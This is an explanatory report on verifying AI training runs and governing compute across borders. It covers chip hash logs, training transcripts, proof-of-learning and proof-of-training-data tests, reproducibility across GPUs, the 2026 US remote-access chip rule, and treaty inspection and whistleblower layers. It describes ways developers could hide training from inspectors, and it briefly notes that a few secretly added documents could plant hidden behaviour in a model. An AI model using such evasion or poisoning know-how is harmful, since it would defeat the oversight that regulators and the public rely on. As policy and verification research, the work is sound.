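A chip registry can locate every chip without showing which model the chips trained. The developer's own record of the training can show that, and it stays with the model when the run moves to new machines. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this record of data, code, settings and checkpoints a training transcript. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

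A dishonest developer could invent a transcript, so inspectors need to compare it with evidence the developer can't easily fake. Shavit proposes getting that evidence from the chips.

### Matching transcripts to chips

The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing anything in the file gives a completely different code. It works like this:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it. The timing is random so that the developer can't swap in other weights just beforehand.
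2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the logged hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. The inspectors then test whether that training would really have led to those weights.

Each hash is a fingerprint of the model and doesn't depend on whose account paid for the chip. Shavit notes that the scheme also works when a developer splits a run among several cloud providers, as long as all the providers use high-end chips. But Shavit mostly treats the developer and the owner of the chips as one party. When a developer rents chips, the provider has the logs and the developer has the transcript, so inspectors need both companies to cooperate.

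The scheme also addresses a simple form of sequential structuring, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short seed, a test that half-trained weights would fail.

### How many chips to inspect

If a share q of the logged work is undeclared, the probability that s random samples include some of it is

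P = 1 − (1 − q)^s.

If 1% of chips are undeclared and inspectors sample 300, the chance of finding at least one undeclared chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a given sample size, this chance depends on the undeclared share, not the total number of chips. If the share is 0.1%, the chance with 300 samples falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 samples to get back to 95%.

This assumes that inspectors can sample from all the chips and that the logs are genuine. Suppose 1% of all work is undeclared, but nine-tenths of that undeclared work runs on chips missing from the registry. Only about 0.1% of the work on the registered chips is then undeclared, so the chance of finding any of it with 300 samples falls to 26%. If all the undeclared work runs on unregistered chips, the chance is zero.

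Moving a run makes it easier to catch this way. In the earlier three-provider example, the developer used 30,000 H100s at each provider. Suppose the world had 15 million H100s, all of them listed, and each logged a hash every ten days on average, as Shavit suggests. If the developer had stayed on the first 30,000 chips, sampling 300 chips would have found the run about 45% of the time. After two moves, nearly 90,000 chips would hold hashes from the run, and the chance would rise to more than 80%. The chips would have to keep their logs after the customer left, so a monitoring scheme should require that.

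Shavit estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

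The true number would be higher, because the formula guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the target size. A fingerprint from early in a run could equally come from a smaller, legal run. Detecting larger runs takes far fewer inspections. Adjusted for this doubling in size, the formula gives about 23,000 inspections a year to catch runs above 10^26 FLOP among 15 million H100s.

### Rerunning parts of the training

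Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much compute as the original. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed rerunning only parts of the run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used at each step. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, measures how much the weights changed between neighbouring checkpoints, and reruns the intervals with the largest changes. Honest training usually changes the weights gradually, so a forger who jumps from one model to another tends to leave a large change between two checkpoints.

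Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. Jia and colleagues would then require a proof for that model too, and for any model before it, which they call a chain of trust. A training run that changes provider would need a similar chain. But the longer the chain, the more likely it is that at least one honest proof fails. If each of three honest proofs has a 99% chance of passing, all three pass about 97% of the time.

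Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge one with less work, including in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The original goal, to stop people from claiming models they hadn't trained, was also too limited for a regulator. A developer hiding an illegal run did train the model, and might be willing to use twice the compute to conceal the run.

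Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed tests, which they call proof-of-training-data, for that harder case. One test relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. If a transcript lists certain documents as training data between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them noticeably better than the earlier one. The verifier needs only a sample of the documents and doesn't have to repeat any training.

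The order of the training data is also fixed in advance by a random seed calculated from the dataset. Changing a single document changes the whole order, so a forger can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and they also examined published models with up to a billion parameters. The tests caught transcripts that joined two different runs. At the join, the weights changed abruptly and the model's memory of earlier data disappeared. The tests also caught developers who skipped some of the data they claimed to have used. Checking 1% of the data in each interval used about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

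Secretly adding data was harder to detect. The memory test missed it because a verifier can't test for documents it has never seen. Rerunning the affected interval revealed the added data, even when it was only 5% of the interval's data, but the verifier first had to pick the right interval. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few intervals without being caught.

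That weakness matters less for compute thresholds than for safety. A few extra documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a model, but they barely change the total compute. To hide a large amount of training this way, a developer would have to add data to many intervals, and rerunning a random sample of intervals would probably expose at least one addition.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, since the American thresholds include it. The model generates much of its own data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order at the start, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training.

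### Why different chips give different results

Rerunning an interval would be a simple test if the same training step always gave exactly the same numbers. It often doesn't when the chip changes. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example using 16-bit numbers:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

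65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. The 16-bit format can't store that number, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chip designs split it differently. Badash and colleagues ran one short multiplication on two Nvidia GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Such differences grow over many training steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights drifted further apart.

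*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, reports this effect in a run that the researchers moved from an A100 GPU to an A10 and back. The run did not resume exactly after either switch. Runs otherwise resumed exactly, including when another run switched between two versions of the A100.

According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can make training repeatable on one platform with one software release, but not reliably across GPU designs or software versions. The container that makes a run portable also helps an inspector repeat it, because it preserves most of the software needed.

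A mismatch between a rerun and a transcript could therefore come from either cheating or rounding. An honest developer who changes chips could produce a mismatch, and a dishonest one could blame rounding for a mismatch caused by cheating.

### Making reruns comparable

The easiest remedy is for the verifier to accept a rerun if its weights end up within a set tolerance of the recorded ones. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the interval, so that long and short intervals are comparable. The verifier has to calibrate the tolerance for each combination of chips, and a wider tolerance makes it easier for small changes to the training to go undetected. A tolerance is probably good enough for checking total compute.

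Srivastava and colleagues proposed logging rounding decisions instead. The developer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation. The rounding removes most small differences between chips. When a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor's weights then match the developer's exactly.

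The method of Srivastava and colleagues worked for every pairing of the three GPU types they tested, on an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The logs took up about 18 MB per step for the language model, even though each step covered only eight short passages. They call storage their main limitation and left training on many GPUs to future work.

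A third approach makes every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that does this, called RepOps, from the company Gensyn. RepOps made training a model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. The 2025 version worked only on a single GPU at a time.

Exact results also make it possible to settle disputes with little computation. If two parties repeat the same training and get different results, Verde finds the first step where they differ, and then the first operation within that step. A referee has to repeat only that operation. The method identifies the right answer as long as one of the parties is honest.

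Gensyn has since used RepOps on a much larger run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. Anyone can repeat any of the run's 80,957 steps on a single machine and get exactly the same result, whether the machine has an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor. The order of the data also stays the same if the number of GPUs changes, which would be useful when a run moves to a cluster of a different size.

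Donaghy and colleagues say that reproducibility made training about five times slower. Their throughput figures imply that it was nearly seven times slower when the run also computed a hash at every step, although they expect to eliminate most of the slowdown from hashing. A fivefold slowdown would raise the cost of the $79 million Llama 3.1 run from the earlier example to almost $400 million. Training OPEN-1B took only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the EU's threshold. OPEN-1B is strong evidence that exact checking works across dozens of GPUs, but no frontier developer would voluntarily accept such a slowdown.

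The last option is to repeat each interval on the type of chip that originally ran it. *EigenAI* (2026) recommends using a single chip design for exact reruns of finished models, and the same reasoning applies to training. An inspectorate could keep a small cluster of each common type. It would have to maintain old chips for as long as it might want to check runs made on them, and it would need access to chips that are harder to buy, such as Google's TPUs.

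Hawkeye could reduce the need for old Nvidia hardware. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and order their sums, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer only has to record which GPU it used, without changing or slowing down its training. However, Hawkeye reproduces only the multiplications, not a whole training step, and ordinary processors would be far too slow to repeat much of a frontier training run.

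Cryptographic proofs would avoid reruns, but they are much further from practical use. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task. Ansari ranks these proofs among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need.

### A run that changes provider and chips

Suppose the developer in the three-provider example uses H100s at Providers A and B but switches to TPUs at Provider C. The transcript would have three segments:

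| Segment | Chips | Starts from | Ends with | Compute | How to rerun it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | H100s | Random weights from a recorded seed | Checkpoint 1 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | On H100s |
| Provider B | H100s | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | On H100s |
| Provider C | TPUs | Checkpoint 2 | Final model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | On TPUs, or on H100s with a wider tolerance |

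Each segment begins with a saved checkpoint, so no rerun has to switch from one type of chip to another. The inspector checks that the weights at the end of one segment are identical to those at the start of the next. The hashes should cover the weights rather than the files, because dividing the model among a different number of chips changes the files but not the weights. If the developer converts the weights to another number format for the TPUs, the transcript must include that step too.

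A developer that left out a segment would have trouble hiding it. Without A's segment, the record would not start from random weights. Without B's, there would be a large unexplained jump between Checkpoints 1 and 2. Without C's, the last checkpoint would not match the released model. The inspector can add up the three segments to get 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then compare each segment with the chip-hours on its provider's bill.

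A developer could do undeclared training between leaving one provider and arriving at the next, but then the last checkpoint at the old provider would not match the first at the new one. The developer could try to hide this by replacing the earlier checkpoint with the later one, but a rerun of the last interval at the old provider would not reproduce the replacement. Inspectors should therefore always rerun the intervals just before and after a move, and choose the others at random.

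Rerunning parts of the training takes much more compute than reading chip logs. If the transcript has 1,000 equal intervals, rerunning 300 of them would take 30% as much compute as the whole run. Rerunning ten would take 1%, which would still occupy 1,000 H100s for about 46 days at half their peak speed. Those ten reruns would have only a 10% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of the intervals. It makes more sense to screen every interval with the memory tests, which take less compute per interval, and rerun the suspicious ones. For this run, the screening would take 1,000 H100s about two months.

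Shorter intervals would reduce the computation needed for each rerun but require more storage. At 16 TB per checkpoint, a trillion-parameter model with 1,000 checkpoints already needs 16,000 TB. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask the developer to repeat a chosen interval on its own machines and save more checkpoints, so that the verifier would have to rerun only a small piece. This would also help if the inspectorate had no TPUs, although a developer that had given up its cluster at Provider C would have to rent one again.

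A transcript is more complicated when a model is trained at several sites at once, because it has to include each site's copy of the model and every exchange of updates. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the result depends on which updates arrive in time, so the developer would also have to log their arrival.

Developers will be reluctant to hand over their data, code and weights. Shavit proposes giving inspectors only hashes at first. The full transcript would go to a small cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. The tests would run there, and inspectors would learn only the results. Building such a cluster would be a substantial project, particularly if it had to include chips from several makers.

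### Runs that nobody declares

If a developer trains a model on chips the verifier doesn't know about and doesn't declare the run, the verifier has no transcript to test and no log to compare it with. The developer could still supply perfect transcripts for all its other runs.

Shavit's chip logs would close this gap only for chips that inspectors know about and that have the logging software. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Some new chips would also be exempt, because Shavit knew of no simple way to tell training from other work. The scheme could therefore reliably detect only training runs too large to be done entirely on unmonitored chips.

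That size could be large. Running at half their peak speed, 2% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for China could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months.

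## Covering workloads that move to another country

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them, as long as the chips were outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from one such company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it home. With the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold about 2,400 chips, roughly what a training run like V4-Pro's needs.

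Several of the usual signs that a training run has moved abroad were missing. The training data crossed the border in luggage, so anyone watching for large transfers between data centres would have missed it. The chips never left Malaysia, so they would have passed a location check. The rental contract was better evidence, but the newspaper reported that the employer had signed it through a company registered in Malaysia.

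Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

US export law allowed this because it controlled the shipment of chips, not their use over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

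### What the US remote-access rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case.

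The duty continues after the chips are sold. If a data centre later starts providing significant compute to such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, or face future export restrictions.

The rule measures "significant" by the speed of the chips, not by the total compute a customer uses. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit operations:

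1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

This is a low limit for a frontier developer. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about eight and a half years to reach 10^26. If the Malaysian servers held H100s, they would have had about three times the limit.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate whether people or companies in the listed countries have any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers. A provider therefore has to ask about minority shareholders, although only the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent determine whether the provider needs a licence.

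The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The customer must use the capacity only for that purpose, and reporting requirements apply, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Compliance will be hard to check because recommender systems also need training, and a provider has only indirect evidence of what kind of model the chips are being used for.

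A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### Does the limit add up a divided run?

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one system. But because the definition depends on how the sites operate, it doesn't appear to count together the chips one customer rents from unconnected providers.

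| How the customer divides its use | Does the limit count it together? |
|---|---|
| Several rooms or accounts in one data centre | Yes, if they serve the same company |
| Several linked data centres | Yes |
| Unconnected providers, one after another | Apparently not |
| Unconnected providers at the same time | Apparently not, unless the training itself makes the sites "linked" |
| Several subsidiaries of one parent | The rule covers each of them, but whether it adds up their use is unclear |

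A frontier developer gains little from this gap. In the earlier three-provider example, each stage used 30,000 H100s. If the developer were Chinese, each provider would be 40 times over the limit and would need its own licence, even if it knew nothing about the other two.

Moving a training run from site to site doesn't help a smaller developer much either, because the limit is on speed. A developer that moved from one 750-chip site to the next would never train faster than 750 chips allow. By contrast, if a FLOP threshold restarts with each provider, a developer could stay under it by switching providers.

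The main gap is parallel structuring, in which a developer splits a workload across several sites that are each just below the limit. Together, the sites could reach 10^26 FLOP in under two years if slow connections reduced their efficiency only slightly. BIS could argue that sites exchanging model updates are linked, since the definition includes digital links. But suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and a provider that hosts one site may have no reason to suspect that the others exist.

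BIS can still fix this, since public comment is open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the way it combines sites key issues for comment. BIS could require data centres to report smaller amounts of compute that they provide to companies from the listed countries, then add up the reports by ultimate parent. That would be much less burdensome than requiring a licence for every small customer.

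### Why the rule looks at headquarters

BIS describes the remote-access control as a logical extension of its existing controls. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the listed countries already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at an overseas subsidiary. The new rule applies the same test to companies that rent remote access to the chips.

A rule based on where a developer or its parent company is headquartered is also sensible for portable workloads. A developer can move a checkpoint from Malaysia to Brazil in an afternoon without moving either headquarters. A rule that named only certain host countries would have to add another each time workloads moved to a country not on the list.

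The test depends on identifying the real customer, which can be difficult, as the Malaysian case shows. The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so it can still apply when a customer goes through a reseller. But an unrelated company could rent the chips and pass on the finished model. Companies can also move their headquarters, as the Chinese-founded AI company Manus did when it relocated to Singapore in 2025.

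The rule does not control what happens to a model after training. It removed the Biden-era export classification for model weights, which BIS had never enforced. Engineers who take a model to their home country on a hard drive would therefore face less legal risk under export law than the company that rented them the servers.

### Early effects and criticism

The rule's effects began long before the February deadline. Sellers refused to supply neoclouds with Chinese customers, and thousands of Nvidia B300 chips went up for sale, many of which had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centre operators began looking for American customers instead. By 26 November, the price of renting a B300 had fallen about 7% in a month, according to Stan, though part of that month was before the rule.

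Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

These reports support the defenders' argument that a government can influence compute through a small number of suppliers, but they don't show that the rule is well targeted. A seller that refuses every neocloud with a Chinese customer also cuts off companies that rent far fewer than 750 chips, even though the rule allows those rentals.

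China's foreign ministry said it would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures without saying what they would be. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". The US Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that the department had opposed the rule to the end.

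Another gap, according to Nanos and colleagues, is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new control covers only exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that never leave the United States.

The most serious objection for monitoring is that the rule may push training to places where foreign governments can't observe it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China and to run finished models overseas. A company renting in Malaysia leaves bills and customer records with a provider that depends on American chips, whereas one training in China on Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones leaves no records that a foreign government can demand. The rule could therefore slow Chinese developers and still leave the rest of the world knowing less about what they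 train.

### Flight to lenient countries

Chinese companies rent compute abroad because of export controls, but any developer that dislikes its own country's oversight could do the same. Even a large model checkpoint can be copied to another country quickly and cheaply.

Moving a workload abroad doesn't remove every legal duty. The EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company sells in the EU, even if the company trained it elsewhere. American authorities with a warrant or other legal order can use the 2018 CLOUD Act to demand customer records that an American provider stores abroad. A developer that moves to an American provider's data centre in Malaysia therefore escapes less oversight than one that moves to a Malaysian provider. A developer escapes the most oversight by training a model for its own use with a non-American provider, in a country that imposes no duties of its own.

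A lenient country also needs enough chips to run the workload. Few countries could offer a new customer 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a government that allowed a cluster of that size would find it hard to keep the cluster secret. Many countries have enough chips for a training run near the EU's threshold, so relocation is a much more realistic danger for runs of that size than for frontier runs.

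### Making chip supply conditional on oversight

Countries that make AI chips could refuse to supply countries that don't oversee the chips' use. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a version of this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify whole countries, rather than individual companies, as meeting a common standard of oversight. Member countries could then restrict exports of AI chips to uncertified countries and refuse imports of products made with those countries' AI.

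One of their models was the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It publishes standards, and teams of experts from other countries assess how well each country meets them. The FATF puts countries with serious failings on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". It cannot punish anyone, but banks become warier of customers in a listed country. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

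For compute, the standard could require a country to register its large clusters, share records of large workloads with other members, admit inspectors, and make providers identify their customers. A developer that moved from one certified country to another would face the same requirements. If it moved to an uncertified country, it would find fewer new chips there each year.

The scheme has more leverage than the FATF in one respect, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, whereas money can come from many places. But a country keeps the chips it already has, and it can turn to Huawei for more. The FATF's record also suggests that countries may pass the required laws without enforcing them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that in most countries the laws still worked poorly. A compute standard should therefore test whether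 the laws work, for instance by asking a country's providers to find a known customer in their records.

The American rule already contains a one-sided version of this idea. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Malaysia could lose access to chips for failing to stop Chinese companies from renting them, but not for ignoring a dangerous run by an American developer. Other countries would have more reason to cooperate with a standard that also applied to the United States.

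### Six layers of verification

Certifying a country works only if outsiders can check what happens there. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues examine how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules for AI work on thousands of high-end chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The layers differ in how much they depend on knowing where a job runs.

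| Layer | What it contributes | Does it depend on knowing where the job runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Signed reports of what each chip has done | No, if every relevant chip has them |
| Devices that record network traffic | Evidence that inspectors can compare with declared work | Yes, because someone has to install them at the site first |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | A check on whether chips are busy when their owner says they are idle | Yes, for the same reason |
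| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know about a violation | No |
| Interviews with staff | A chance to compare different people's accounts | No, but inspectors have to know whom to interview |
| Intelligence gathering | Clues to undeclared sites and projects | No, and it may reveal the location |

The two layers of on-site equipment could track a job from one monitored data centre to another if both had the devices. They would collect nothing at an undeclared site. The chip features would travel with the hardware, but they are far from ready for use against a state willing to tamper with them. For the next few years, the three layers based on people are therefore the main protection against a run at an unknown site.

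The layers are only useful together if they are independent. A secret run at an undeclared site would escape both kinds of on-site equipment, and using old chips without security features would remove a third layer. A government that also kept the project to a small, loyal staff would have weakened five of the six layers. Treaty members therefore shouldn't multiply the layers' separate failure rates as though they were independent.

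### A treaty with compute caps

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires members to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they begin. The cap applies to the training run, so moving a run to another member country wouldn't restart the compute count.

The registration rules make enforcing the cap depend less on finding the right job, because a run that moved would normally go from one declared site to another. The 14 days' notice for moving chips wouldn't apply to jobs, which can move in minutes. Inspectors would therefore need current usage records from every facility as well as a list of its hardware.

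This agreement would be much more intrusive than the American rule. Its registration threshold would be 16 H100-equivalents, compared with 750 for a licence under the American rule, and it would apply to everyone, not just companies from listed countries. Whether the agreement is justified depends on how dangerous the banned models would be, which can't be determined by monitoring. Its practical weakness is that a country that stayed outside would have no duty to register its clusters or report its runs. Members would have to rely on chip controls and intelligence to find out what that country was doing.

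### Whistleblowers

Some checks don't depend on what software a developer uses. An engineer who knows that a company split a run between two countries can report it even if the two parts used different containers, accounts and chips.

Financial regulators have shown that rewards can produce useful information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion since the programme began in 2011. A compute regulator could do the same, but only if its fines were large enough for the reward to justify risking a career. It would also need to accept reports from abroad and protect the people who make them, because a law that covers only employees in California would do little for a technician at a Malaysian data centre.

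Governments can silence people much more effectively than companies can. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s while building up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A secret training run would need far fewer people and might last only months. A whistleblower programme can still make officials nervous about whom they trust, but other countries shouldn't treat the absence of reports as evidence that a government is complying.

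### Purchase and trade records

A developer can change its software quickly, but it can't get thousands of chips without someone buying and shipping them, which can leave records for inspectors to check. In 1995, UN inspectors used suppliers' records to show that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

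Nanos and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI servers. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so the gap suggests that servers reached China through other countries. The category includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, but the servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which points to AI hardware.

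SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that would be 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is much lower, at 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, but its range includes 1.2 million, and SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year later. The two estimates roughly agree, but neither shows which companies have the chips or what those companies have trained.

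Records of electricity contracts, cooling equipment and rental payments could narrow the search to particular buildings. These records are most useful when the supplier is in another country, because the buyer's government can't easily alter them. A state that makes its own chips and equipment leaves far fewer of these records abroad. China increasingly makes its own, at least in the case of Huawei's chips.

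### Short-notice inspections

An inspector at a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers and ask for the rental contracts without examining any code. If a workload has moved to another country, the contracts should still show who used the machines and when. The inspector can then ask a colleague in that country to visit the new provider.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which the other country has no right to refuse. No country used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the diplomatic damage of accusing another state and finding nothing, or a retaliatory inspection at home. A compute treaty could reduce that problem by making some inspections random and routine, so that a visit wouldn't imply an accusation.

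Inspections also have to come at short notice. In 2004, satellite images showed that Iran had demolished buildings and removed soil at Lavizan-Shian, a suspected nuclear research site in Tehran, before international inspectors could visit. Nobody could remove 100,000 AI chips over a weekend without attracting attention, but staff could erase the model and its logs in minutes. Inspectors who arrived a day late might find the cluster but no proof of what it had been used to train, unless the chips had kept their own records.

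A state can refuse inspections, as North Korea did when it expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002 and 2009. Other governments would then know that something was probably wrong, but not how large the training run was or whether it had finished. They could stop supplying chips, which would limit the country's next run more than the current one.
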